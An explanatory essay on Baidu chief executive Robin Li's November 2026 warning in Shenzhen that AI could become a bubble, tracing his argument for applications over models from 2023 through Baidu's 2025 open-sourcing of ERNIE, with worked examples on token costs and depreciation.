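# Robin Li's November 2026 AI bubble warning and his case for applications over models

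## Baidu, Robin Li and the four layers of the AI industry

Baidu is a Chinese technology company that began as a search engine and now also sells AI products, AI models and the computing power that both run on. Its co-founder, Robin Li (Li Yanhong), is chairman and chief executive. On 17 November 2026 he told a summit of business leaders in Shenzhen that worries about an AI bubble could come true if heavy spending on AI does not bring companies higher profits, according to AsiaOne's *Baidu CEO says AI investment must deliver profits to avoid bubble* (2026), a Reuters report.

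Since 2023 Li has also argued for putting applications first. In his view, AI's value comes mainly from the products that people and companies use, so effort and money should go into those products rather than into building ever more models.

Li's bubble warning does not obviously follow from his case for applications over models, since a company can put applications first and still lose money on them. Whether the warning is right depends on what happens at the companies that buy AI. Baidu itself makes applications, but it also designs chips and rents out computing. Renting out computing supplied all the growth in its AI revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to the figures in Caixin's *财报公告* (2026), a sponsored article.

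### From search advertising to AI

Li earned a bachelor's degree in information management at Peking University. In 1991 he moved to the United States to begin a doctorate in computer science at Buffalo, but he left three years later with a master's degree. In 1996, while working for a New Jersey division of Dow Jones, he wrote RankDex, a method for ranking web pages in search results. Larry Page's patent on PageRank, the method behind Google, cites RankDex. Li founded Baidu with Eric Xu in January 2000 and became chief executive in 2004. He owns roughly 18% of the company but controls 59% of the votes, so if Baidu doesn't do what he recommends, other shareholders are probably not the reason.

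Baidu's search engine is free to use and earns money from advertisers, who bid to have their links appear near the top of the results and pay each time somebody clicks. The arrangement works because a search such as "used piano Wuhan" shows what the person wants to buy. Baidu listed on Nasdaq in 2005, and by December 2025 its main app had 679 million monthly users, according to *Form 20-F*, its 2025 annual report to the American securities regulator. Baidu also says in the report that steady income from its internet business makes its heavy research spending possible.

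Some of that money has gone into AI since 2010, at first to match searches with pages more accurately. Baidu publicly turned to AI in 2016. DoNews' *百度世界2026，李彦宏讲了一件所有CEO都关注的事* recounts that the theme of Baidu World, the company's annual conference, was "AI is the new Electricity" that year, and that Li told the audience AI would follow the mobile internet. In March 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Baidu launched its own chatbot, ERNIE Bot.

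Baidu's early advantage did not last. *Baidu CEO defends heavy AI investments as competition heats up* (Lim, 2025) describes models released by Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and the start-up DeepSeek. In November 2023 Baidu began charging a subscription for the best version of ERNIE Bot, and said it was the first company in China to do so. In April 2025 it made the chatbot free again, citing better models and the falling cost of running them.

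By October 2025, about 70% of Baidu's mobile search result pages contained AI-generated material. Users who find the answer at the top of the page presumably have less reason to click on links, and advertisers pay for clicks, so AI may be shrinking the advertising business that financed it. When Baidu (2026) published its results for 2025, Li called AI "the new core of Baidu".

### One invoice, four layers

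In Shenzhen, Li divided the AI industry into chips, cloud infrastructure, large models and applications. Following one job down through these layers shows what each one does. Suppose a clerk in a furniture maker's finance department asks an AI agent to check a supplier's invoice before payment. All prices in this example are invented.

An agent is an AI program that uses tools to carry out a task of several steps with little supervision. This one opens the invoice, looks up the matching order in the furniture maker's accounting system, compares quantities and prices, and reports that the supplier has billed for eighty chair frames but delivered seventy. It belongs to the application layer, the only layer the clerk sees. The furniture maker might pay the agent's developer RMB0.50 for each invoice, though many developers charge a monthly subscription instead, as Baidu does for most of its AI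 applications. Li also counts Baidu's driverless taxi service, Apollo Go, among those applications.

At each step, the agent sends text to a foundation model, which does most of the reading and comparing. A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model on which developers can build many different products. Baidu's are called ERNIE. The model handles text as tokens, units about the size of a short word or part of a longer one, and writes its reply one token at a time. It keeps no memory between calls, so the agent has to send the invoice, the order and its own notes again at every step. If the agent makes five calls, sending 3,000 tokens in the first and 500 more each time, the model reads 20,000 tokens in all and, in this example, writes another 1,500.

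Model providers usually charge separately for tokens read and tokens written. At RMB2 per million read and RMB8 per million written, the agent's developer owes the provider RMB0.04 for reading and RMB0.012 for writing, or about RMB0.05 in total. The bill depends on how many steps the agent takes, and is the same whether or not the agent notices the ten missing chair frames. Selling access to models over the internet and charging by use is called model-as-a-service. Baidu's platform for this, Qianfan, offers ERNIE alongside models from other developers.

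The model provider in turn needs machines. A model consists of parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. ERNIE 5.5 Flash, which Baidu previewed in November 2026, has 280 billion, of which it uses 14 billion for any one token, according to Xinhua's *李彦宏首提“组织进化三原则”，判断AI下一幕是智能组织* (2026). Each parameter in use requires roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model of this size would need something like 600 trillion operations for the invoice. Ordinary computers are far too slow for this, so the provider needs accelerators, chips that do many simple calculations at once. The best-known kind is the GPU, or graphics processing unit, first designed for video games.

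Cloud infrastructure consists of data centres full of such chips, together with the power supply, the networks and the software that lets many chips work as one machine. A model provider can own this infrastructure or rent it. Baidu rents out accelerators by subscription and calls the business GPU cloud. Subscribers pay for time rather than tokens, so they bear the risk of idle machines until the contract ends and that risk returns to Baidu.

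Customers rent accelerators for training and inference. In training, engineers create a model by having it predict each next token in a huge amount of text and slightly adjusting its parameters to improve its predictions. Inference is running the trained model, as in the invoice check. Training costs the same however many customers the model attracts, while the cost of inference rises with every request. According to Caixin, Li said at Baidu World 2026 that training used to account for most of the demand for computing, but that the two now matter equally. He expects inference to drive demand for chips in the long run, as agents spread.

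Chips are the bottom layer. The cloud operator buys them from a designer such as the American company Nvidia, and pays for them before anyone has checked an invoice. Baidu has its own line, Kunlun, and its engineers have tuned ERNIE 5.5 Flash to run faster on one Kunlun chip, the P800. The newer M100 is already on sale, and Baidu plans to release the more powerful M300 in 2027. Baidu's data centres use a mixture of Chinese and foreign chips.

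The furniture maker pays the agent's developer, who pays the model provider, who pays the cloud operator, who has already paid the chip designer. In the example, the developer keeps about RMB0.45 of the RMB0.50 to cover costs and profit. In the real industry, the split has looked more like the reverse. Li said in November 2025 that the chip layer had taken most of the value and that returns shrank towards the top (Fan, 2025, *Baidu unveils new Kunlun chips*). The split is partly due to timing, because cloud operators buy chips for customers they expect in later years, so chip designers can earn a great deal while application sales are still small. That spending will lead to losses if the customers never come.

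Few companies work at all four layers. Baidu describes itself as "one of the very few", and argues that owning the whole chain makes its services cheaper and more reliable. Li has given another reason, which fits a little awkwardly with putting applications first. He told a Baidu World audience that to get far more value out of models and applications, "companies must regain control over the chip layer", in the words of NetEase's *Baidu Pushes Into AI Chip Development as Large Models Drive Demand*. Amazon, Microsoft and Google design chips too, and Google also has a cloud business, the Gemini models and a search engine. At such companies, some of the payments in the chain become transfers between departments, while outside customers can buy at whichever level they like, whether that is a finished agent, tokens or a rented machine.

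Li's four layers are one of several divisions of the industry that Baidu has used. Tech Strategy's *A Primer on ERNIE and Baidu's AI Tech Stack* quotes an older version made up of chips, frameworks, models and applications. A framework is the software toolkit engineers use to build and train models; Baidu's is PaddlePaddle. The annual report for 2025 keeps the framework but replaces chips with cloud infrastructure. The current Chinese slogan, 芯云模体, stands for chip, cloud, model and agent, and Li says this structure took shape between 2016 and 2026, according to Yicai's *百度李彦宏：AI下一幕是智能组织* (2026).

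In its accounts, Baidu divides its core AI business in yet another way, into AI cloud infrastructure, AI applications and AI-native marketing (advertising products built around AI). It groups model-as-a-service with GPU cloud under AI cloud infrastructure, so readers can't simply look up what Baidu earns from its models.

### Why a chip bought today weighs on later profits

Buying accelerators is capital expenditure, meaning spending on assets that last for years. Accountants spread the price over the accelerators' expected working life instead of subtracting it all from profit in the year of purchase. The amount subtracted each year is called depreciation.

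A hypothetical cloud operator pays RMB500,000 for a server full of AI chips and expects to use it for five years, so depreciation is RMB100,000 a year. Power and maintenance cost another RMB30,000 a year. Customers pay well for the server at first, but the rent it earns falls each year as faster chips arrive.

| Year | Rent (RMB thousand) | Running costs | Depreciation | Profit | Cash in or out |
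|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 30 | 100 | 30 | −370 |
| 2 | 150 | 30 | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| 3 | 130 | 30 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 4 | 110 | 30 | 100 | −20 | 80 |
| 5 | 90 | 30 | 100 | −40 | 60 |
| Total | 640 | 150 | 500 | −10 | −10 |

The server looks like a good investment for two years but loses RMB10,000 over its whole life. Even if the operator buys nothing more after the first year, it still faces the later charges, because it has already spent the RMB500,000 and has not yet recorded all of it as an expense. A company that is adding servers quickly also finds it harder to judge its own performance, because most of its servers are new and still earning their highest rents.

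Sometimes the operator has to record a fall in the server's value all at once. Suppose that at the end of the third year the server's book value is RMB200,000, but the operator expects it to bring in only RMB140,000 more after running costs. The operator must then write the server down to its current worth, perhaps RMB130,000, and record the RMB70,000 difference as an immediate loss. Depreciation for the last two years drops to RMB65,000 a year. The fourth year now shows a profit of RMB15,000 instead of a loss of RMB20,000, although the server's earnings before depreciation haven't changed.

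Baidu's depreciation rules resemble those in the example. It depreciates computer equipment in equal yearly amounts over three to six years and assumes the equipment will then be worth nothing. At the end of 2025 it held computer equipment that had cost RMB63.5 billion, and depreciation on all its fixed assets that year was RMB7.4 billion. It also took a write-down of RMB16.2 billion as of 30 September 2025, more than twice the year's depreciation, citing in particular "the rapid iteration of AI technology". The write-down covered the long-lived assets of Baidu's main business as a group, so readers can't tell from the figure how much of the loss came from chips.

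## The warning in Shenzhen and what kind of bubble it describes

Leaders of the 21 member economies of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) met in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November 2026. On 17 November more than 2,000 officials and business people gathered there for the opening of the CEO Summit. Li sat on two panels that day, one in Chinese and one in English, according to The Paper, a Shanghai news site.

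### Two panels in one morning

Tian Wei, a presenter at the English-language broadcaster CGTN, moderated the first panel, which was about the region's economy. The other guests were Robin Zeng, founder of the battery maker CATL; Simon Trott, chief executive of the mining company Rio Tinto; and Suzanne Clark, head of the US Chamber of Commerce. Judging by that line-up, this was probably the panel in English. Li went through his four layers and argued, as Caixin reported, that the lower three release their value only when companies and other organisations use AI. One of his examples that day was the driverless taxi. He said that road accidents kill more than a million people a year and that driverless cars are about ten times as safe as human drivers, so he would like more economies to open their roads to them.

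Zeng asked Li whether the models that scientists use were good enough yet, and whether anyone had built an "AI Einstein". Li said not yet, according to the Securities Times. He said AI can work diligently for days or even months on a problem that somebody has set, but is still poor at finding problems. Later that morning he made a similar complaint about business, saying that the models are strong but companies have yet to find the right uses for them.

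Li gave the bubble warning on the second panel, which was about building an open and inclusive "ecosystem" for AI. He sat with the heads of the Chinese bank ICBC, the accounting firm PwC and Mastercard, and with Wang Xingxing, the founder of Unitree, which makes humanoid robots. As 唐 (2026) describes in *聚焦APEC｜如何共同做大亚太AI合作蛋糕，工商大咖这样说*, the session opened with each guest summing up AI in 2026 in a phrase beginning with "most". Mastercard's chief executive chose "most creative", Wang chose "most exciting" and Li chose "most urgent".

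Wang said that the public sees only some of the progress, and that breakthroughs are coming faster out of public view. But his robots still generalise badly. A robot trained in one setting needs retraining before it can work in another. He wants one that can start work in any home straight away, and thinks this breakthrough may be close. If it comes, manufacturers that now build tens of thousands of robots a year might have to build millions.

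Wang was waiting for better models, while Li thought the models were already strong and the companies using them were behind. Yicai found no contradiction, since Wang and Li run different kinds of business. That seems right, although Wang's case complicates the argument for focusing on applications instead of models, because a household robot is an application held back by its model.

### What Li said and what the headlines said

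Yicai's article has the fullest quotations from the second panel. Li says that AI technology has advanced very quickly over the past three years, that investment has perhaps doubled or more each year, and that everyone has spent a lot of money on computing. He says AI creates value in the applications built on top of the models, but most companies have not seen clear growth in revenue or profit from using it. He warns that if the industry fails to deal with this, "the concern that AI might be a bubble could well become a reality", in the English of the Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Yicai Global's *Unitree, Baidu Founders Split AI Outlooks* (2026) words the warning slightly differently. Li probably gave it in Chinese, in which case both versions are translations and small differences between them mean little.

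A more important difference is that The Paper reports that "many" companies have seen no obvious gain, while Reuters, Yicai and AFP's *Le patron du géant chinois Baidu pointe le risque de «bulle»* (2026) all report "most". If he said "many", the typical customer could still be doing well while a large minority was not. He probably said "most", since three of the four news organisations report it.

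Caixin also uses "most", but the summary under its headline reads, in translation, that if most companies have not increased their profits after using AI, then AI has a bubble. Li had just said that most companies have not. Together, these statements imply that a bubble already exists. In the other accounts he made the milder claim that one could form if nothing changes.

Some reports emphasized spending on computing rather than the companies that use AI. The headline on the news portal 凤凰网 was about huge investment in computing and disappointing applications, and the item under it said Li warned of a bubble if the application layer goes too long without a breakthrough. A Yicai news flash that credited the Securities Times used nearly the same sentence, so both probably repeat a single paraphrase. TechNode's *Baidu's Robin Li warns of AI bubble risk* (2026) also mentions infrastructure spending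 in its full headline, but its first sentence says the risk depends on whether businesses turn adoption into higher profits. AFP's English version, *Head Of China's Baidu Warns of AI 'Bubble' Ahead of APEC Talks* (2026), opened with the companies adopting AI.

Li did talk about spending, so the headlines about it aren't false, but he raised it as background. If the amount of spending were the problem, the obvious cure would be to spend less, but Li asked for better uses of AI.

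Two accounts from that afternoon also misreport which companies the bubble depends on. 信報's *深圳APEC丨百度李彥宏:AI商業化日益緊迫* (2026), which draws on foreign news reports, and 凤凰网's commentary *百度CEO李彦宏敲响警钟* (2026) both say it depends on companies that invest heavily in AI. A reader could easily take those companies to be Baidu, Alibaba and others that buy chips by the thousand. In Yicai's and Caixin's reports, Li is talking about companies that use AI. The two groups can have opposite fortunes, at least for a while, because a cloud company may do very well renting machines to customers who get nothing for their money.

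### From heavy spending to a bubble

Put in order, Li's argument goes like this:

1. Spending on AI has roughly doubled every year for three years, if not more. The price of renting computing has risen quickly, and so has the number of tokens people use.
2. Applications have spread less than expected.
3. Most companies that use AI have seen no clear rise in revenue or profit from it.
4. If that lasts, the bubble that people worry about could become real.

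Spending that doubles three times grows eightfold, so applications would have had to spread very fast to keep up. Li did not say whose expectations they had missed, or by how much.

Token use can soar while applications spread slowly, because it can rise without new customers. If the developer of the invoice-checking agent redesigns it to make ten calls instead of five, the model reads 52,500 tokens for the same invoice, up from 20,000. Token counts therefore measure how much text the models process, but are weak evidence of how many companies have found a use for them.

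Li's argument depends most on the third step, but he supported it with no survey or figure in any of these reports. Others in Shenzhen were more optimistic. Clark, on his first panel, said that the small American businesses using AI most were also hiring fastest, which is encouraging but is not the same as profit. Karan Bhatia of Google said on another panel that the company's AI was cutting costs in several industries. Lei Jun, who runs the electronics maker Xiaomi, was closer to Li. He admitted that the AI industry is generally anxious about making money, according to *APEC观察｜如何让AI惠及更多人，十余位企业家支招* (林, 2026). These remarks don't establish whether most adopters gain.

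Li's argument is missing a step between the third and the fourth. A company that earns nothing extra from AI has wasted some money, but that alone does not make a bubble. His conclusion also requires customers without returns to stop paying, which he did not say in any of the accounts.

Suppose the furniture maker from the earlier example checks 40,000 invoices a year at RMB0.50 each, so that the agent costs it RMB20,000. Its finance department is no smaller and catches no more mistakes than before, so the owner cancels the contract when it comes up for renewal. The agent's developer loses RMB20,000 a year, but the model provider loses only the roughly RMB2,000 that the developer spent on tokens. Even if the provider had been spending all of that on rented servers, it would take eighty such cancellations to remove the RMB160,000 that one new server earned in its first year. A few disappointed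 customers would therefore hardly affect the cloud operator's revenue. If most customers were disappointed and cancelled, the drop in revenue would be very clear, and the operator would still have years of depreciation ahead.

Customers don't always act on it, though. Some will keep paying because their competitors do, or because they expect the benefit to come later. The television maker TCL has been running contests between 30 engineers working without AI and six engineers with an AI model. The six were more efficient in the first round and drew the second, according to 林. A company with results like that might well keep paying for AI before any gain showed in its accounts. Demand for computing also comes from households that pay for chatbots and from AI developers that rent machines for training with investors' money. Li's missing step is plausible, but it could take years, and other buyers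 could replace some of the lost demand.

Li's other remarks that day seem at first to conflict with his bubble warning. He said that computing was scarce worldwide, that nearly every company needed AI cloud services, and that buying so much computing was turning internet companies like Baidu, which used to own few physical assets, into asset-heavy businesses. He also mentioned the Token Exchange, Baidu's new marketplace for access to models, as a way to ease the shortage. That same week, DeepSeek users reported limits on their chats, which the service attributed to a lack of capacity, according to TechNode.

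A shortage can lead to a glut. High rents give cloud operators a reason to order more machines, but by the time the machines arrive, customers may have finished experimenting and begun asking what they got for the money. Li's explanation, according to 信報, is that there is no lack of demand for AI and that people need time to understand the technology. If he is right, the outcome depends on whether customers understand it before their budgets run out.

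In these accounts, he gave no date for any of this, did not mention share prices and did not call on anyone to cut investment. He called AI an "inevitable trend" and said that its share of revenue would keep rising; 凤凰网 took him to mean Baidu's revenue. According to the Beijing News, he advised companies to find suitable uses for AI and then reorganise themselves around it, and described the ability to do this as a further layer above applications. Five days earlier, at Baidu World, he had presented the "intelligent organisation" as the next big thing in AI. His advice therefore also suited what Baidu had just been promoting, which is a reason to check his diagnosis but does not make it wrong.

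### Three things people call a bubble

In Yicai's Chinese version, Li referred to the AI bubble "that everyone worries about" but did not elaborate. People use the term for at least three different worries.

In finance, a bubble usually means that an asset, such as a share in a chip company, is priced higher than its future earnings can justify. Buyers pay that price because they are too optimistic about those earnings or because they expect to resell at a higher price. Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, was describing this kind of bubble in October 2026 when she told AFP that a loss of confidence in AI's future profits could bring down share prices and endanger financial stability. Investors were nervous about the same kind of bubble on the day Li spoke, with Nvidia about to publish its first results since its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned.

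"Bubble" can also mean overcapacity, when an industry builds more than customers will keep paying for. The waste is then in the data centres themselves, regardless of their owners' share prices. Some people use the word for a crowded young industry just before a shakeout, in which most of the companies fail and a few take over their customers.

These often occur together, but they don't have to. Suppose a hundred companies sell AI services from 1,000 leased servers, all in use. Together they have RMB100 million left each year after all costs, and they expect this to continue indefinitely. An investor who wants a 10% annual return would pay RMB1 billion for all the shares, or RMB10 million per company. We can now change one thing at a time.

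Suppose first that overexcited investors bid the shares up to RMB3 billion. When their excitement fades, the price falls back to RMB1 billion, and anyone who bought at the top has lost two thirds of their money. The servers are as busy as before, and every company is still in business.

In another version, the companies lease 250 more servers at RMB100,000 a year each, on contracts they can't cancel, and nobody ever uses them. The leases cost RMB25 million a year, which leaves RMB75 million. The shares therefore fall to RMB750 million, which is what they are now worth. A fifth of the servers are idle, but the shares are fairly priced and each company still makes money.

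Finally, suppose everyone knows that one of the hundred companies will end up with all the customers and leases, but nobody knows which. Each has a 1% chance of being worth RMB1 billion, so RMB10 million is still a fair price for any of them (leaving aside the cost of waiting). Ninety-nine will close, but an investor who bought all hundred at that price would lose nothing.

| Case | Price of all shares (RMB million) | What they are worth (RMB million) | Servers leased | Servers in use | Companies left |
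|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Overpriced shares | 3,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Excess capacity | 750 | 750 | 1,250 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Shakeout | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |

In practice, overpriced shares make it cheap to raise money. Some of that money goes into data centres and some into companies that should never have started. When those companies fail, they stop renting servers, and the cloud operators' shares fall too.

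Li's argument fits excess capacity best. It starts with spending on computing and depends on whether the companies at the top of the chain have a reason to keep paying for it. If they stopped, share prices would probably fall, because investors in chip and cloud companies are counting on those sales, but the argument would hold even if AI shares were cheap today. The excess capacity he warns about is still in the future. Its usual signs are falling rents and idle machines, and Li reported rising rents and a shortage. Because this kind of bubble can't be measured yet, anyone who wants to test his warning now has to look at the third step, the profits of the companies that use AI.

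### The 1% prediction of 2024

Li had talked about an AI bubble before. At a Harvard Business Review conference in October 2024, he compared AI with the dot-com bubble, the late-1990s boom in internet companies that ended in a crash. He said that probably "one percent of the companies will stand out and become huge", as quoted in Tech.co's *Baidu CEO Says AI Bubble Will Burst*, which credits The Register for the story.

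Two reports turned that into a prediction that 99% of AI companies would die. Tech.co wrote of their "demise", and Au, in a short item for the news site Bamboo Works, said Li predicted that only 1% would survive. The quoted sentence is weaker than either, because a company can fail to become huge and still stay in business for decades. But both accounts say Li expected a bubble to burst, and Au adds that Li saw this as the normal course of a new technology after the first euphoria.

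Li's 2026 warning makes a different claim from his 2024 one, although both times he used the word "bubble" and stayed optimistic about AI itself. In 2024 he was talking about which of the companies that sell AI would do well. He treated the burst as inevitable and expected it to leave behind a few very valuable companies. His 2026 warning was about the companies that buy AI. He thought the industry could still avoid this bubble and wanted it to act quickly.

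The 2024 prediction and the 2026 danger could each come true without the other. If the furniture maker and thousands of companies like it profit from AI, but nearly all of them buy it from the same few suppliers, then the 2024 prediction is right and the 2026 danger has passed. If they earn nothing from AI and cancel, the suppliers could be left with idle data centres, but most could still survive because many of the biggest have other income, such as Baidu's advertising revenue.

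The later claim is also more serious for Baidu. Tech.co suspected that Li counted Baidu among the likely survivors in 2024, and a shakeout is not so bad for a company that expects to gain its failed rivals' customers. Baidu would be much worse off if those customers had decided that AI isn't worth paying for.

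## What Li said about models and applications from 2023 to early 2026

Li's advice to the APEC summit, to look for better uses of AI, was at least three years old. On 15 November 2023, also in Shenzhen, he told the X-Lake Forum that China had too many large models and too few products that used them. He counted 238 Chinese models by October, up from 79 in June, but hardly any successful AI applications that the public would recognise, according to *Chinese tech companies’ frenzy over AI large language models* (Deng, 2023).

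Li said that "constantly redeveloping foundational large models represents an enormous waste of social resources" (Confino, 2023). He said China needed a million "AI-native" applications, not a hundred large models. By AI-native he meant products built around what the new models can do, as Tencent's WeChat was built around the smartphone.

Li said that besides technology companies, businesses in many other industries, and even cities, were stockpiling chips and building data centres to train their own models from scratch. Many of them had no sustainable business model, according to Table.Media's *Baidu CEO warns against resource waste in AI race* (2023).

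Li compared a large model to an operating system. Smartphones needed only two, Android and iOS, but developers built a huge variety of apps on them, and a few of those developers, such as Uber, became major companies. He asked for an industrial policy that would encourage applications. *'More AI native apps needed'* (Han, 2023) reports that he also expected powerful models to set off the boom in applications, so somebody still had to build those models.

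Li had said much of this in September 2023, at a conference held by Baidu's cloud business. He said that models produce no value directly and that applications are the reason they exist. He told entrepreneurs that competing over large models was pointless and that they would find better opportunities in applications, according to uSMART's *百度(09888.HK)李彥宏:AI大模型的存在意義在於應用* (2023). Li dates the view to the beginning of that year.

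### Three claims that are easy to confuse

These early speeches already mix three claims:

- Duplication: too many companies build the same kind of model.
- Dependence: a model without applications is worth nothing.
- Earnings: applications will earn more than models.

Li's "enormous waste" remark is about companies duplicating each other's models, and his remark that models produce no value directly is about models depending on applications. His advice to entrepreneurs comes closer to the claim about earnings but doesn't amount to it, because somebody with modest savings has better odds opening a restaurant than founding an airline, whichever industry earns more in total.

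None of the three claims implies either of the others. For example, if fifty labs sold nearly identical models to researchers who used them directly, and nobody had built a product on top, most of the labs would be redundant. But their models would make money and applications would make none, so only the duplication claim would be true.

Suppose there are only two labs, with very different models, and each model is useless until a software company builds a product around it. The software companies can't buy models from anyone else, so the labs can charge them nearly everything the products earn. In this case the dependence claim is true and the other two are false.

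The earnings claim can also be true on its own. Ten labs might each make a model for a different trade and make some of their sales directly to users, while a few makers of accounting and design software earn ten times as much as all the labs together. In that case, no model would be redundant, and every model would be worth something without an application.

The strength of the dependence claim depends on what counts as an application. If any use of a model counts, the claim is true but trivial, since nobody pays for something nobody uses. If an application has to be a separate product, the claim is too strong, because people have paid for chatbots that are little more than a model with a text box. Applications also depend on models. The invoice-checking agent from the earlier example would be worth nothing without one, so the claim doesn't show which of the two deserves more effort.

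The duplication Li criticized as wasteful was probably helping the applications he wanted, because the providers of 238 similar models have to compete on price. In the invoice example, the agent's developer collects RMB0.50 and pays the model provider about RMB0.05. If all but two providers had taken Li's advice and stopped, the remaining two might charge RMB0.30, and the developer might have to pay it.

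### The speeches of 2024

In December 2023, at an event in Beijing, Li repeated that the spread of large models was wasteful. According to Sun (2024), he also urged companies to use models to improve their main business figures instead of chasing scores on isolated tests. In April 2024, according to Sina Technology's *Li Yanhong's internal speech revealed*, he told Baidu employees that AI start-ups should not make the model their core strength, because building one takes too many years and resources.

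Li made his bluntest statement on 4 July 2024, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. He told the industry to compete on applications instead of models, because a foundation model without applications "is not worth a penny", according to a Chinese-language report in the newspaper Wenhui Daily. *Baidu CEO slams China's 'War of a Hundred Models' as resource-wasting* (Chen, 2024) reports that he mocked the stream of "epic" updates and asked, "Where are the applications? Who benefits from them?"

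In the same speech he again complained about duplication, saying the "war of a hundred models" had wasted a great deal of computing power. But he conceded that it had also made China better at catching up with the world's most advanced models.

Li also warned against what he called the super-app trap, the belief that an AI product has to reach a billion daily users to succeed. He preferred "super capable" applications that do a great deal for one industry. His example was a courier service whose customers can send a parcel by submitting a photo or a sentence. Placing an order used to take more than three minutes on average and now took 19 seconds, and a model handled over 90% of after-sales problems, according to Sina Technology's *Li Yanhong* (2024). This is decent evidence that a model becomes useful through an application, but it doesn't show who earns the money, since the courier may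 have passed the whole saving on to its customers.

Others at the conference had different priorities. Zhang Peng, chief executive of the model developer Zhipu, said the most important thing was to make models more like people, which would require them to handle more than text. Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba's cloud business, said applications were not good enough for the existing models, models were not good enough for the existing computing power, and computing power was not good enough for the existing energy. Wang's view that every level needs work seems more sensible than choosing one.

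Li's remarks inside Baidu that September are hard to reconcile with the idea that models matter little. When an employee asked about the view that no barriers remained between large models, Li disagreed. He said developers tune their models to do well on published tests, so rankings make the models look closer in ability than they are in use. He expected the gap to widen, to the benefit of companies that kept investing for years or even decades. He added that a company that always stayed six months ahead might have 70% of the market, according to Wallstreetcn's *Baidu CEO Robin Li's internal speech on the three major cognitive biases* (2024).

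If a small lead is worth that much, having the leading model is very valuable. Li could still advise most companies not to compete for that lead, because most would fail, so the speech is compatible with the duplication claim. But the speech fits poorly with the earnings claim, because a provider with 70% of the market could charge applications a lot.

In October he predicted that about 1% of AI companies would become huge. At Baidu's annual conference on 12 November 2024, themed "Applications are here", he said that models now had the basic capabilities in place and that AI applications were about to have a "shining moment". ERNIE was answering 1.5 billion calls a day from software that used it, 30 times as many as a year earlier, according to Yicai Global's *This round of AI LLM boom is not a bubble*. Six months before the conference, when the figure was 200 million, Li had told executives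 that a tenfold rise within a year would be a success.

Li was reasonable to take the thirtyfold increase in calls as a sign of real demand. Call counts, like token counts, can rise without new customers, but an increase that large probably required some new customers.

On the afternoon of the conference, he repeated to two technology journalists that a model creates no direct value until somebody builds a product on it that enough customers want. He also compared AI to an industrial revolution that would remake society over 30 to 50 years, according to 扬帆出海 (2024), a Chinese site for companies expanding abroad. But two years later, in Shenzhen, he described AI as "most urgent".

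### Why Li preferred closed models

Throughout 2024 Li also argued that developers should keep their models closed, which means keeping the parameters private and selling access. Developers of open models publish the parameters so that anyone can download, run and modify the models. Baidu kept ERNIE closed, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, while Meta and Alibaba released open models.

One of Li's reasons for keeping Baidu's models closed source was income. "Being closed source allows us to make money," he told staff in April 2024, and that money pays for computing and attracts talented people, according to TechNode's *Open-source models make little sense, says Baidu CEO* (2024).

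He also thought people misunderstood openness by comparing models with software. A programmer who finds a fault in Linux, the open operating system, can read the code, fix it and send the fix back for everyone to use, but reading a model's parameters doesn't reveal why they have the values they do. Meta invited outsiders to contribute to its open model, Llama, but still did most of the work, as Liu (2024) reports in *Open-Source AI Models Are Relatively Insignificant, Baidu's Li Says*.

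His third reason was cost. He said an open model needs more parameters to match a closed one, which makes it slower and more expensive to run. Many customers also share the machines that run a closed model, whereas a company that downloads an open model has to find its own. In September 2024, he said Baidu kept the machines running ERNIE more than 90% busy.

The server in the earlier depreciation example costs RMB130,000 a year, including running costs. If it could process 100 billion tokens a year at full use, a million tokens would cost about RMB1.44 at 90% use. A company that ran an open model on its own server and kept it only 10% busy would pay RMB13 per million.

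The arithmetic is right, but it supports using shared machines, which can run open models too. Any cloud company can download the parameters, sell access to thousands of customers and keep its servers as busy as Baidu's. Li's best commercial argument against open models was therefore an argument for buying from a cloud provider such as Baidu.

Li stated these views with great confidence. In July 2024 he called open models an "intellectual tax", roughly a fee people pay for not knowing better, according to TMTPost's *Without Applications, AI Models and Chips Like DeepSeek are Essentially Meaningless*. But he kept his case for applications separate from his case for closed models, saying in the same speech that both open and closed models are useless without applications (Liu, 2024, *Use of Large Language Models Is More Important Than Tech*).

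### What changed after DeepSeek

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open model that performed about as well as the leading American models at a fraction of the cost. People began to ask whether AI companies needed to spend so much on data centres. On 11 February a UAE minister interviewed Li on stage at the World Governments Summit in Dubai.

Li said that a company that wants to stay at the front of a fast-moving technology has to keep investing and use more computing to try many different things. It might one day find a shortcut that trains a model for $6 million, he said, but by then it will have spent billions learning which direction to take (Fan, 2025, *No time for domestic AI to rest on laurels*).

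This is a fair point about DeepSeek's low costs, because the price of one successful training run leaves out the failed attempts before it. It also complicates what Li said in 2023. He might reply that a few leading companies should spend heavily on models while everyone else builds applications, which would be consistent. But he also said in Dubai that innovation can't be planned, and that nobody knows when or where it will come. If so, nobody could have said in 2023 which of China's 238 models were wasteful, and some of the duplication was part of finding out what worked.

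In the same week, Baidu announced that it would open-source its next models from June. On 18 February an analyst asked Li why. According to Sriram and Mo in *China's Baidu says DeepSeek success inspired open source move*, he replied, "One thing we learned from DeepSeek is that open-sourcing can greatly help adoption." They add that ERNIE had struggled to gain wide use. Li explained that people try open models out of curiosity, and that he wanted customers to be able to try ERNIE 4.5 more easily than earlier versions.

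Baidu published ten versions of ERNIE 4.5 on 30 June 2025, under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them, including for profit. The Decoder called it a major reversal. TMTPost's *Baidu Open-Sources Wenxin 4.5 Series Models* describes how Baidu gave away the parameters and the code for running the models, while also selling access to them through Qianfan. Li had overlooked this arrangement in his cost argument. It lets customers pay Baidu for the efficiency of shared machines or download the models instead.

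Li had reversed Baidu's policy and his estimate of what openness could do for a business, but he kept some of his earlier views about open models. Later in 2025, he told TIME that "open weight" was a more accurate term than "open source" because outsiders get the parameters but not the training data, so they can't reproduce the model. He had made nearly the same point against open models in July 2024. He also told TIME that he did not think open source was the key to creating value.

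Robin Li still held that the value of models depends on their applications after he reversed his position on open source. On the February call, he said that models become truly valuable only when they solve real problems on a large scale, whether they are open or closed, according to Li Dan (2025) in *Baidu Says to Open-Source Best Model Ernie 4.5 is its Answer*.

### From too many models to "lots of models"

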